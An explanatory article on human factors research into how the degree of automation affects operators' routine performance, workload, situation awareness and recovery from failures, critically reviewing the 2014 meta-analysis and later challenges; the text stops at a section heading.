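# Degree of automation and human performance in complex work: the trade-off hypothesis and the case against it

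## Degrees of automation and the predicted trade-off

The trade-off hypothesis is the claim that automating more of a task improves the joint performance of person and machine while the machine works, but makes the person cope worse when it fails. It comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and grew out of studies of pilots and industrial plant operators in the 1970s and 1980s. It has influenced advice on how much of a job to hand to a machine. To test it, researchers first need a way to tell which of two systems is more automated.

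### Stages and levels

Suppose a hospital patient's blood pressure is falling, and a nurse is treating it with a drug from an infusion pump, which pushes fluid into a vein at a set rate. In the manual version, the nurse takes the readings, works out why the pressure is falling, picks a new dose and sets the pump. A machine can take over any of these steps. A bedside monitor can collect the readings and sound an alarm when one goes out of range. Software can combine the readings into a diagnosis, such as infection rather than bleeding. It can also recommend a dose, and the pump can change its own rate.

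Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, turned these steps into four stages of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. They meant the model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They also warned that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it. For example, a nurse who no longer sets the pump now has to monitor it.

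The level of automation is how much of the work the machine does within a stage. The idea goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They were already asking how the operator's control varied with the "degree of automation".

In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris used five modes of automation, which MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, later described in a report on aviation. In the infusion pump example, the nurse chooses and sets the dose when there is no automation. With decision support, the software suggests a dose, but the nurse still decides and acts. In the consensual mode, the software decides on a dose and resets the pump if the nurse agrees. In the monitored mode, it does so unless the nurse vetoes the change.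 Under full automation, it does so without the nurse's involvement.

Parasuraman and colleagues divided the range into ten levels, while some aircraft operators recognise only three. The number of levels matters little as long as everyone agrees on their order. A bigger problem is that moving up one level can change two things at once. Between decision support and the consensual mode, the software takes over both choosing the dose and setting the pump, so a difference in the nurse's behaviour could come from either change.

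### Ranking one system above another

The degree of automation (DOA) combines stage and level into one ranking. In a set of slides, NASA describes level as the amount of a person's mental and physical work that the machine replaces. One system has a higher DOA than another if it works at a higher level in the same stage, at the same level in a later stage, or at a higher level in a later stage. A pump that resets itself unless the nurse objects ranks above one that waits for the nurse's approval, and manual work ranks lowest.

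This is ranking by dominance: a system comes out ahead only if it leads on at least one count and trails on neither. In a simplified notation, write each system as a pair (s, l), where s is the latest stage it automates and l is its level there. System B then has a higher DOA than System A when s(B) ≥ s(A) and l(B) ≥ l(A), with at least one of the two strictly greater. Most comparisons in experiments pass this test easily, because automation of a later stage usually comes on top of automation of the earlier ones. Some pairs fail it in both directions:

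| Stage | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing information | High level: software settles the diagnosis alone | None: the doctor makes the diagnosis |
| Selecting an action | None: the doctor chooses the treatment | Low level: software lists several possible treatments |

System A has a higher level of automation, but System B automates a later stage. They can't be ranked by degree of automation because nobody has a scale for how much automated diagnosis is equivalent to a small amount of automated treatment choice.

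Adding scores for stage and level does not settle which of two systems is more automated. If the stages are numbered 1 to 4, and a low level scores 1 point and a high level 3, then System A (stage 2, high level) scores 5 and System B (stage 3, low level) scores 4, so A looks more automated. But the stage numbers only show order, and 1, 2, 5 and 6 would show the same order. With those numbers, A still scores 5 but B scores 6. For the same reason, a ranking by degree of automation holds only among the systems a researcher has compared, and the third-highest degree in a study of pilots need not be the same amount of automation as the third-highest in a study of surgeons.

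This is less of a problem for experimenters, who build several versions of one system that can be clearly ranked, than for practitioners. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who have spent two decades on simulator studies of people controlling industrial processes, collected some practitioners' complaints in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018). They cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had written policies around a simple hierarchy of levels. Several of those airlines concluded from experience that no such hierarchy existed. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off independently, in many combinations, and the airlines rewrote their policies to allow this. Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 workshop of petroleum engineers at which a speaker asked whether anyone found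 levels of automation useful for designing drilling systems, and nobody said yes. The workshop is only an anecdote, but the airlines had encountered the problem shown in the table above in real flight operations.

### Four predictions

For systems that do line up, the trade-off hypothesis predicts four things as the DOA rises.

- Routine performance improves. This is how well operator and automation together do the task while the automation works as intended.
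- Workload falls. Workload is the mental demand of the task, which researchers measure with rating scales or by giving the operator a second task and seeing how well that one goes.
- Situation awareness (SA) declines. SA is the operator's grasp of the current state of the system and of where it is heading.
- Failure performance declines. This is how well the operator copes when the automation stops, makes an error or meets a case it cannot handle.

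The psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues named this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, illustrate it with software that helps surgeons navigate inside the body. While the software works, surgeons using a more automated version should be faster and more accurate and find the operation less demanding. When it errs, they should perform worse than surgeons whose less automated version errs. Wickens and colleagues base the claim mainly on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, which found all four trends.

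The fourth prediction is that an automation failure harms performance more at a high DOA than at a low one. An experiment that varies only whether the automation works, and not the DOA, cannot test this, because people are expected to do worse when automation fails, whatever the DOA.

The predictions also give the direction of each effect but not its size. Failure performance might decline slightly with every increase in DOA, or it might hold steady over a wide range and then drop. The difference matters to designers, because in the second case they could automate up to the drop without making failure performance worse.

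### Why a failure should hurt more

The four predictions are linked by one chain of events. Once the pump adjusts its own rate, the nurse has less to do for this patient, so workload falls. The nurse sensibly spends the spare attention on other patients, but therefore looks at the first patient's readings less often, and after a while no longer knows how the pressure has changed or how much drug the pump is giving. Researchers call an operator "out of the loop" when the operator has stopped following a process closely because a machine runs it. If the pressure sensor then slips and the pump keeps raising the dose in response to a false reading, the nurse has to notice, work out what has happened and take over, starting with information that is an hour old. A nurse who had been setting each dose by hand would have had a reason to look at the readings every time.

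Bainbridge (1983) described much of this in *Ironies of Automation*, long before anyone pooled the experiments. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, where designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the rest and step in when something goes wrong. She pointed out that operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They used that time to form predictions and tentative decisions, not just to learn the current values. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has had no time to prepare in this way and must act on very little information.

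The operator cannot avoid the problem by watching more closely, either. Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies of vigilance, which found that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective visual attention to a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms are not working. Some managers made operators write down the readings at intervals, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault, because the controller keeps correcting for it and the trend shows on the display only when the fault is too large to correct.

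Bainbridge also argues that operators' control skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. A former expert who has spent a long time monitoring may control the process like a beginner when taking over. The operator also tends to take over when the process is already going wrong and needs unusual handling. Bainbridge's last irony is therefore that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

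People can lose awareness much faster than they lose skill. A nurse can lose track of a patient within an hour, while the ability to judge a dose by hand would take far longer to fade. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can detect a loss of awareness but will mostly miss a loss of skill, so a short study that finds no harm from automation does not refute Bainbridge's argument about skill loss.

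The predicted trade-off can also fail at its first step, the reduction in workload, if the machine creates new work. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which people performed worse with a computer's help. They still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. This kind of help keeps operators in the loop but increases their workload.

### The case for a middle level

Endsley and Kiris directly tested the link between awareness and recovery by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialist field, and then making it fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. They considered several possible explanations: people might have grown complacent and stopped paying attention, the automation might have changed the feedback they received, or they might have shifted from working the problem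 out to watching the machine do it. The results suggested that this shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. How much awareness people lost also depended on their level of control.

Based on that finding, Endsley and Kiris proposed that an intermediate level of automation would work best. If passivity reduces SA, a system that leaves some decisions to the person should preserve SA and still save work. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, studied a wider range of levels in a dynamic control task, in which the situation keeps changing while the person works. Having the system carry out actions helped people under normal conditions, but people relieved of that work recovered less well when the automation failed.

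Whether a middle level is best depends on the shape of the trade-off. If SA and failure performance hold up until the machine takes over nearly everything, a middle level gives most of the benefit with almost no loss, and Endsley and Kiris are right. If each step up reduces them, a middle level is only a compromise, and its value depends on how often the machine fails and how much harm a failure does. The NASA slides suggest that a transparent display, which shows what the automation is doing and why, should reduce the damage without lowering the DOA, because the damage results from lost awareness.

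Jamieson and Skraaning dispute that the predicted trade-off carries over from simple laboratory tasks to complex work. Their 2020 paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reports an experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, a working replica of a whole control room driven by a model of the entire plant. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the predicted effects on workload and on performance when the automation failed did not appear. Wickens and colleagues respond that the experiment was not a proper test, and they consider the question still open for complex work.

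Whether the trade-off hypothesis holds matters to anyone who supervises a machine. A nurse who keeps choosing each dose, instead of letting a machine choose it, gives up some speed and convenience every day. If the hypothesis holds, the nurse is more likely to catch a false reading. If it does not hold in real hospitals, the patient gets slower treatment without being any safer.

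## The 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments

The case for the trade-off hypothesis rests largely on a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey, which pooled the results of earlier experiments. By then researchers had been comparing degrees of automation for more than twenty years. Some had found the predicted trade-off, some had found no extra harm from a higher degree of automation, and Endsley and Kiris favoured a middle level. Most of the experiments were too small to settle the question alone.

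Onnasch et al. searched research databases, journals in the field and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards, and asked colleagues for technical reports not available from publishers. They kept the 18 studies that compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure. The tasks ranged from air traffic control to steering a robot arm and repairing a simulated spacecraft.

### From results to ranks

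The experiments used different tasks and machines, so comparing their results required a common scale. One of the four researchers ranked the systems within each experiment from lowest to highest DOA, and two others checked the ranking. Manual work had rank 0 in every experiment that included it. In all 18 experiments, every pair of systems had a clear order.

The researchers then sorted the measures into six groups: routine performance, return-to-manual performance, performance on a second task while the automation worked, performance on that task after the automation stopped, rated workload, and SA. Return-to-manual performance is only one kind of failure performance, measured when the automation stops completely and people have to do the task by hand. When the automation kept running but gave wrong advice, Onnasch and colleagues treated following that advice as a sign of poor SA instead.

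A standard meta-analysis records the size of each effect, but few of the 18 papers reported this, and leaving out the others would have removed much of the evidence. Onnasch and colleagues therefore ranked the outcomes too, using statistical significance. Two systems received different ranks if they differed significantly (p < .05, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a gap less than one time in twenty) and the same rank otherwise, however far apart their averages were. When an experiment measured one outcome in several ways, the researchers merged the rankings into one.

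They compared the two sets of ranks with Kendall's tau, a correlation for ranked data that runs from −1 to +1. To calculate it, take every possible pair of systems in an experiment. In some pairs the system with the higher DOA also has the higher outcome (call their number C), in some it has the lower outcome (D), and in some the outcomes are tied (T). With N pairs in all, and no ties in DOA, the formula is

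τ = (C − D) / √(N × (N − T))

Suppose an experiment compares a low, a middle and a high DOA, and people perform significantly better with the high one than with either of the others, which do not differ. Of the three pairs, the two that include the high DOA favor the higher level, so C = 2 and D = 0. The low and middle DOAs tie, so T = 1. Tau is then 2 / √(3 × 2), or 0.816. It would be the same whether performance with the high DOA was slightly better or twice as good, as long as the differences were significant.

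Several of the 18 experiments compared only two systems. Such an experiment has a single pair, so its tau can only be +1, −1 or 0. (For a tie, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the researchers entered 0.) A small but significant difference between two systems therefore scores higher than the result in the example above, even if the gap in that example was huge.

For each outcome, Onnasch and colleagues averaged the taus from all the experiments that measured it, then tested whether the average differed from zero in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

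### A failure trial in a simulated spacecraft

In one of the 18 experiments, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*) had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system kept oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within their target ranges until a fault, such as a leaking valve, set off an alarm. The student then had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took. Meanwhile, the student had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

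The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid. The second had an aid that diagnosed the fault, and the third had one that also listed the actions to take. The fourth group's aid did both and then carried out the actions once the student confirmed them. The three aids support information analysis, action selection and action implementation respectively, so they rank clearly by DOA.

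After a training day, the students worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in Block 1. The three aided groups had their aid in Blocks 2 to 4, where it diagnosed all 18 faults correctly. Block 4 then ended with a seventh fault, which the aid diagnosed wrongly, and this was the first failure trial. The researchers had told the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses, but the students did not know when it would err. In Block 5 all groups worked by hand, which tested return-to-manual performance.

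While the aids worked, students who had them diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, compared with about 91% for the unaided group. Users of the most automated aid identified a fault in about 21 seconds, compared with 28 seconds for users of the other two aids, even though all three aids gave the same diagnosis. They also kept oxygen in range for longer and reported the largest fall in workload. Manzey and colleagues traced the extra speed to less checking. When confirming a diagnosis meant intervening in the system as well as reading values, users of the most automated aid more often skipped the confirmation steps.

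Six of the 14 students whose aid only diagnosed faults accepted its wrong diagnosis, as did seven of those whose aid also recommended actions and five of those whose aid carried them out. Those differences are well within chance. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Students therefore did worse with a wrong aid than with none, but more automation did not make their diagnoses measurably worse.

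Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see the error. But these 11 spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the 11 looked at the numbers without taking them in, much like the operators in Bainbridge's account who copied down readings.

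The return to manual control in Block 5 did show a disadvantage of higher DOA. Students whose aid had left the repair actions to them kept oxygen in range better than they had in Block 1, presumably because of practice. Students whose aid had carried out the actions did slightly worse than in Block 1. The difference was significant once the researchers combined the two less automated groups, but they called the evidence weak. The groups did not differ in how many faults they diagnosed correctly, and all diagnosed faults faster than at the start.

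The meta-analysis gives this experiment a tau of −.816 for return-to-manual performance. This matches the worked example with the sign reversed, because performance was worse at the highest DOA and tied at the other two. A weak effect on one of three measures therefore produced a value close to the maximum.

For SA the experiment has a tau of −.707. Four conditions make six pairs, and if unaided students do better than each of the three aided groups and those groups tie, tau is −3 / √(6 × 3) = −.707. This pattern matches the results for the wrong diagnosis. The meta-analysis therefore counts a comparison between some automation and none as evidence about the degree of automation.

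### The averages and their significance

Five of the six published averages are in the predicted direction. The sixth, for performance on a second task after the automation stopped, is zero and comes from only three experiments, so the table below omits it. A positive value means that the outcome rises with DOA. The last column gives the p-value calculated from the published t statistic, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of experiments minus one.

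| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | t | Published p | p from the same t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .51 | 4.03 | < .001 | < .001 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | −2.18 | .031 | .031 |
| Second task, automation working | 8 | .29 | 2.02 | .042 | .041 |
| Rated workload | 12 | −.24 | −1.28 | .056 | .11 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | −1.81 | .049 | .050 |

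The improvement in routine performance is the firmest result. Of the 16 taus, 12 are positive, three are zero and one is negative. Improvement was also the least surprising prediction, since few people would build an automated system that worsened performance when it worked properly.

The evidence on workload is weaker than the published p of .056 suggests. With 12 experiments there are 11 degrees of freedom, so a t of −1.284 gives a one-tailed p of about .11. The published value is half that, so somebody may have halved the p-value twice, which makes the result look closer to significance than it is. The experiments are also split: six found lower workload at higher DOAs, four found no difference, and two found that workload clearly rose. Performance on a second task, the other measure of workload, offers some support, but five of the eight experiments that measured it found no effect of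 DOA.

The correction raises the p-value for SA only from .049 to .0503, but the result now just misses significance. With 10 degrees of freedom, a one-tailed test at the 5% level needs a t of 1.812, and the published value is 1.809. So small a change is unimportant in itself, but an asterisk in a table is not enough to establish a loss of SA. Five experiments found that SA fell with DOA, four found no difference and two found that it rose. Onnasch and colleagues advise caution about the link between DOA and SA because they had so little data.

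Only half of the experiments measured return-to-manual performance, the outcome that matters most to the hypothesis. Five of the nine taus are negative, two are zero, one is almost zero and one is .33. The p of .031 comes from a one-tailed test, which tests for an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test, which also covers the possibility that more automation helps people recover, gives about .06.

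Comparing results within experiments favours the hypothesis more than these averages do. Eight experiments have a tau for both routine and return-to-manual performance. In seven of them, tau is higher for routine performance, and in the eighth both are zero. Differences between laboratories cannot explain this pattern, because the same people did the same task under both conditions. However, the pattern would also appear if a higher DOA improved routine performance and had no effect on return-to-manual performance, so it is weaker evidence that a higher DOA harms the latter than that it improves the former.

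### The step from analysis to action

Onnasch and colleagues then asked where along the range the losses arise. They suspected that the important step is from automation that helps people understand a situation (acquiring and analysing information) to automation that helps them act on it (selecting and carrying out actions). Six of the 18 experiments compared systems on either side of that line. In those six, the average tau was .68 instead of .51 for routine performance, and −.90 instead of −.34 for return-to-manual performance.

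The researchers explained this with the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember better what they have produced themselves. A nurse who works out a dose has to think about the patient's condition and will still remember some of that thinking if the pump fails an hour later, whereas a nurse who approves the software's dose can skip it. On this account, a machine can collect and interpret information at little risk, and the danger begins when it also chooses what to do. The researchers concluded that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where a return to manual control is a serious concern.

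It is an appealing explanation, and −.90 is a striking number. But only two of the six experiments have a value for return-to-manual performance. One is the spacecraft experiment by Manzey and colleagues, at −.816. The other, at −1, came from the same Berlin laboratory and used the same simulated spacecraft. The two average −.91. The remaining four experiments contributed to the routine average only. (Their published values, with those of the Berlin experiments, average about .74, so the reported .68 slightly understates the benefit.)

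Neither Berlin experiment found that moving from automated analysis to automated selection harmed later manual performance. In the experiment described above, students whose aid recommended actions performed as well after returning to manual control as those whose aid only diagnosed the fault. Manual performance suffered one step later, when the machine carried out the actions. The benefits also appeared at that step, since students identified faults almost equally fast with the diagnosing and recommending aids. The students seem to have lost practice in stabilising the oxygen supply by hand, not the understanding that comes from choosing an action.

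The other Berlin experiment compared two aids, one that diagnosed faults and one that also carried out the repairs. It skipped the stage in between, so it cannot separate the effect of handing over the choice of repair from the effect of handing over the repair work. It was also a study of sleep loss, in which 32 students worked one session by day and another in the early morning after more than 20 hours awake. Those with the more automated aid had much more trouble returning to manual control at night than by day, while those with the diagnosing aid did not. Because the researchers reported the problem as a difference between night and day, the tau of −1 may apply more to exhausted operators than to operators in general.

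Much of the overall result also depends on these two experiments. The other seven values for return-to-manual performance average −.17, with a t of about −1.2, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Removing two of the most negative values was bound to shrink the average, so the calculation does not show that the decline in manual performance is unreal. But the nine experiments are less independent than the t test assumes. Endsley, Kaber or both co-wrote four of them, and Onnasch and Manzey co-wrote the two from Berlin. If people lose manual skill quickly on a laboratory's task, every experiment that uses that task will repeat the result.

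Some better evidence for the proposed boundary comes from two earlier experiments that Manzey and colleagues describe, though neither contributed to the −.90. One involved airline pilots facing ice on the aircraft, and the other a simulated military command task. In both, a wrong aid did more harm when it recommended a specific action than when it only supplied information. Onnasch and colleagues included both experiments in the meta-analysis, but no participant had to resume the task after a complete breakdown, so neither experiment has a return-to-manual value. They test whether people resist bad advice, and on that question they support the boundary more directly than the Berlin experiments do.

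The Berlin students may have reacted differently because all three of their aids gave the same wrong diagnosis. The more automated aids also listed actions or carried them out, but the students had the same error to catch. If a system diagnosed the situation correctly but recommended the wrong response, an operator with a recommending aid would face an error that an operator with only an information display would not.

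Manzey and colleagues also mention a result that does not fit the boundary. In an earlier experiment with essentially the same spacecraft task, people whose aid acted unless they vetoed it recovered better from a breakdown than people whose aid only recommended actions. The first group had spent more time checking the diagnoses. But their aid gave them a fixed time to veto an action, and Manzey and colleagues point out that the difference in time pressure, along with strong practice effects, makes the result hard to interpret. Still, it suggests that how long a system waits for its operator can matter as much as its DOA.

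### What significance ranks leave out

A more general weakness of the method is that it counts any nonsignificant difference as a tie, even though significance depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect. *Why vote-counting is bad* gives an example of three studies that each estimate an effect of about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Only one is significant, and one of the other two has a larger estimate. Counting significant results would suggest that the studies disagree, although their estimates agree closely.

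McKenzie and Brennan (2019) call vote counting based on statistical significance "unacceptable" in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook, which is a standard manual for reviews of medical research. Onnasch and colleagues did more than count votes, since tau uses the order of several systems. But the objection still applies because significance determines every rank that goes into tau. They could have ranked the systems by their observed averages, whether or not the differences were significant, which would have kept the direction of small effects. The handbook accepts counts of direction when effect sizes are missing.

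The error can be in either direction. Small experiments often miss real effects, and each miss pulls the average towards zero. Onnasch and colleagues say they may have underestimated the trends for this reason. But a weak effect that just reaches significance counts as much as a strong one, as the −.816 from Berlin illustrates. The averages therefore don't measure the size of the effects. A tau of .51 for routine performance and −.34 for return to manual does not mean that the benefits of automation outweigh its drawbacks, or even that they are larger.

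The averages also give every experiment equal weight, whereas an ordinary meta-analysis gives more weight to larger and more precise studies. The sleep-loss experiment, with 32 students and two aids, influences the return-to-manual average more than the experiment with 56 students and three aids, because an experiment with two conditions can only score zero or one of the extremes.

The measures of SA are a further difficulty. Some experiments measured it directly, for example by freezing the simulation and asking participants about the state of the system. Others provided only indirect signs, such as participants missing a problem that the automation had not flagged or following its wrong advice. Poor awareness could cause these errors, but so could misplaced trust in the automation, even when people know the readings well. The errors are arguably themselves instances of poor performance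 in failures. If so, a correlation between lost SA and poor performance in failures is partly built into the definitions and cannot confirm that one causes the other.

A study of a simulated robot arm shows how much can depend on this sorting. *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations* appears to be the published version of an experiment that Onnasch and colleagues listed as in preparation. Its 36 participants moved the arm with automation that recommended camera views or controlled the arm's path. Later stages of automation improved performance and lowered workload while the system worked, but severely impaired performance when it failed, as the trade-off hypothesis predicts. The meta-analysis has no return-to-manual performance value for this experiment, so that impairment did not enter the −.34. It gives the experiment an SA value of −1 instead. The published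 study set out to measure performance and perceived workload, so the SA value probably came from errors. The narrow definition of failure may therefore have left some of the best evidence for the hypothesis out of the −.34.

Jamieson and Skraaning applied the same ranking procedure to their own data and wrote that they had "lingering questions" about whether the procedure supports any conclusions about DOA. Onnasch and colleagues wrote that their results "fairly conclusively" confirmed the hypothesis, but they listed the small number of studies and the reliance on ranks as limitations, and said that the data could not show whether the trade-off was linear.

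That last limitation undercuts one of their conclusions. They argued that a middle DOA is not best, since every increase seems to raise the risk of poor manual performance. But tau only detects a general upward or downward trend, so an experiment gets −.816 whether performance drops only at the first step or only at the last. In the Berlin experiment with three aids, students could move from no aid to a diagnosing aid and gain accuracy and speed with no measurable loss when they returned to manual work, though they became vulnerable to a wrong diagnosis. Whether a middle DOA is a good choice may therefore depend on whether the automation is more likely to stop working or to give wrong information.

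Onnasch and colleagues also checked whether other features might explain why only some experiments showed a trade-off. The number of simultaneous tasks, the type of display and the participants' experience made no visible difference, but with so few experiments only a very large difference would have stood out. They had especially little data for comparing levels of experience, since the participants were students in all but four of the 18 experiments.

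## The four earlier studies that did not rely on students

In 2018 Jamieson and Skraaning challenged the trade-off hypothesis by examining who had taken part in the 18 experiments. They accepted that Onnasch and colleagues had chosen the experiments sensibly, but noted that students could learn most of the tasks in a few hours and that only four experiments had participants who were not students. In those four, Jamieson and Skraaning saw little sign of the predicted effects. They concluded that the meta-analysis might help people design automation for simple work, but there was too little data to apply it to complex work.

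Two of the four experiments concern drones, or unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs). Calhoun, Draper and Ruff (2009) studied how people route them, and Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2007), had each participant manage attacks by four drones at once. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave air traffic controllers an aid for detecting conflicts, in which aircraft are on course to come too close to each other. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave commercial pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft.

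Jamieson and Skraaning copied the values below from the meta-analysis and added a row for their own nuclear experiment, which they had not yet published. Each value is a Kendall's tau, positive when the outcome rises with DOA. A dash means the meta-analysis gives no value.

| Study | Routine performance | Return-to-manual performance | Second task, automation working | Second task, automation stopped | Workload | SA |
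|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and colleagues | −.816 | – | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Cummings and Mitchell | 0 | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sarter and Schroeder | 1 | – | – | – | – | – |

Ten of the 12 values are zero. The 1 for the icing experiment fits the hypothesis, and the −.816 contradicts it.

Twelve of the student experiments have a value for routine performance. The average is .66, and 11 of the 12 values are positive. The four experiments in the table average .05, but that figure is very imprecise because it comes from only four values, which range from −.816 to 1. Jamieson and Skraaning guessed that removing these four would make the hypothesis look stronger for student tasks, and it does, raising the average from .51 for all 16 experiments to .66.

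The table is even less informative about failures, because only the controllers have a value for return-to-manual performance. It therefore raises some doubt about whether automation helps experienced people when it works, but provides almost no evidence on whether a higher DOA harms them when the automation fails.

### Students, soldiers and experts

Participants who are not students may still lack expertise in the task. Calhoun and colleagues recruited military personnel who were novices at the routing task. Jamieson and Skraaning list the participants in the scheduling experiment as active-duty military personnel, but Cummings and Mitchell recruited a mixture of undergraduates, graduate students, officer trainees and active-duty personnel, chosen for having some drone, military or pilot experience. The 12 participants were 26 years old on average. None of them could have been an expert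 in the task, because it simulated a job that the researchers expected to exist in the future. They all learned it in 90 to 120 minutes.

The controllers and the pilots were experts, but the controllers worked under unfamiliar rules. Their simulation represented Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots choose their own heading, altitude and speed and are mainly responsible for keeping their distance from other aircraft. Controllers would step in only when two aircraft came too close. The icing experiment therefore came closest of the four to testing people in their own job.

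Jamieson and Skraaning's case is weaker than a count of four studies suggests. They selected the experiments by whether the participants were students, but drew a conclusion about complex work. Two of the four tested novices on a new task, much as the student experiments did.

It also weakens the meta-analysis's claim that experience did not change the trade-off. Onnasch and colleagues counted three of the experiments as tests of experts, but their only return-to-manual value from experts was the zero from the controllers, which is not enough to show whether experts handle failures better or worse than students.

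### Trends with six people and with twelve

Endsley replied to Jamieson and Skraaning in 2024, arguing that three of the four experiments tend to support the hypothesis. Endsley thought the differences were in the predicted direction, although none was statistically significant (p = .16 for the routing experiment, .07 for the scheduling experiment and .14 for the controllers). Endsley attributed the lack of significance in the two drone experiments to their small samples. The routing experiment had six participants, and the scheduling experiment had three for each version of the system.

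Samples this small can easily miss a large effect. Suppose two groups of three people use different versions of a system, and the true difference between the versions is 0.8 standard deviations, conventionally considered large. A standard t test at the 5% level would detect it only about one time in eight. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the difference would have to be about three standard deviations, so that nearly everyone with the better version outperformed nearly everyone with the worse one. The zeros for the drone experiments are therefore very weak evidence that DOA had no effect.

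But small samples also produce trends by chance. If DOA made no difference, a gap large enough to give a p of .16 would still appear about one time in six. Each gap would also be equally likely to go in either direction, so all three experiments would go in the predicted direction one time in eight. A trend is a reason to repeat an experiment with more people. To judge whether the effect might matter in practice, a designer would also need the size of each difference and its margin of error, which neither Endsley nor Jamieson and Skraaning provide for these experiments.

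In the routing experiment, people responded more slowly at a higher level of automation when the automation was unreliable, but the difference was not significant (p = .16). Endsley reports that Calhoun and colleagues blamed the small sample. This difference cannot be the source of the −.816 in the table, because it would have counted as a tie. That value must come from some other measure on which people did significantly worse with more automation. That result would contradict the claim that automation improves routine performance, while the slower responses would support the claim that it makes failures worse, but neither result is reliable with only six participants.

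The scheduling experiment does not support Endsley's reading. Cummings and Mitchell asked each participant to supervise four drones attacking enemy air defences. The drones flew themselves, and each had to hit its targets within set time windows. Participants rerouted them when something unexpected happened and could ask to move a target's deadline. They completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with 13. Their score depended mainly on how many of the right targets they destroyed and how often they checked the damage afterwards.

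The researchers randomly assigned three people to each of four versions of the decision support:

- The manual version listed the schedule as a table of text.
- The passive version showed it as a colour-coded timeline.
- The active version added a forecast of periods when the participant would be overloaded, and recommended which deadlines to move.
- The super-active version had the timeline without the forecasts. It armed and fired the weapons itself unless the participant vetoed the action, with up to 30 seconds' warning.

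Cummings and Mitchell report that the active version was the worst for performance, whereas Endsley describes the version that acted unless vetoed as the worst, especially when there were many unexpected events. In the busier session, people using the active version scored significantly lower than people using any of the other three, which did not differ significantly. In the quieter session, none of the versions differed. The p of .07 (.076 in the paper) comes from a test of whether the four versions differed in any way, so it does not show that performance fell as DOA rose. Cummings and Mitchell write that people can perform better overall with the version that fires by itself, though they advise against it for weapons because the consequences of a mistake are so serious.

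The active version worked as designed but harmed performance because of how people used its forecasts. The display highlighted possible overloads up to 15 minutes ahead, although those more than a few minutes away were much less certain. Under pressure, participants treated them all as equally likely. They made many requests to move deadlines, which added to their work and distracted them from what the drones were doing at the time.

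The four versions are also hard to rank, although the meta-analysis treats their order as clear. Going from the active to the super-active version removes help with planning but adds automatic firing. The two medical systems in the first section could not be ranked for much the same reason. Even a clear ranking may not predict much about performance. Cummings and Mitchell mention an earlier drone experiment by Ruff and colleagues in which people did better when the automation asked for their consent than when they worked by hand or could only veto its actions. Cummings and Mitchell considered consent closest to their own active version, which did worst.

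The results for SA are mixed too. During the sessions, participants used a chat window to answer questions about the situation. Those with the super-active version scored highest on understanding the current situation, but the difference between versions was not significant (p = .084). Cummings and Mitchell suggest that these participants had more time to watch the screens because they had less to do. The version made no difference to how well participants predicted what would happen next.

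The closest thing to a failure test came when a chat message cancelled a target. If the participant missed the message, the super-active version could still fire on that target. Participants destroyed eight wrong targets, seven of them in the busier session. These errors were more common with the manual and super-active versions than with the two in between, but the difference was not significant. Cummings and Mitchell attribute the errors with the super-active version to automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer does without looking for evidence against it. That may be right, but participants who fired every weapon by hand made the same kind of error, so some of the mistakes may simply have come from overlooking a message.

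### The controllers' six zeros

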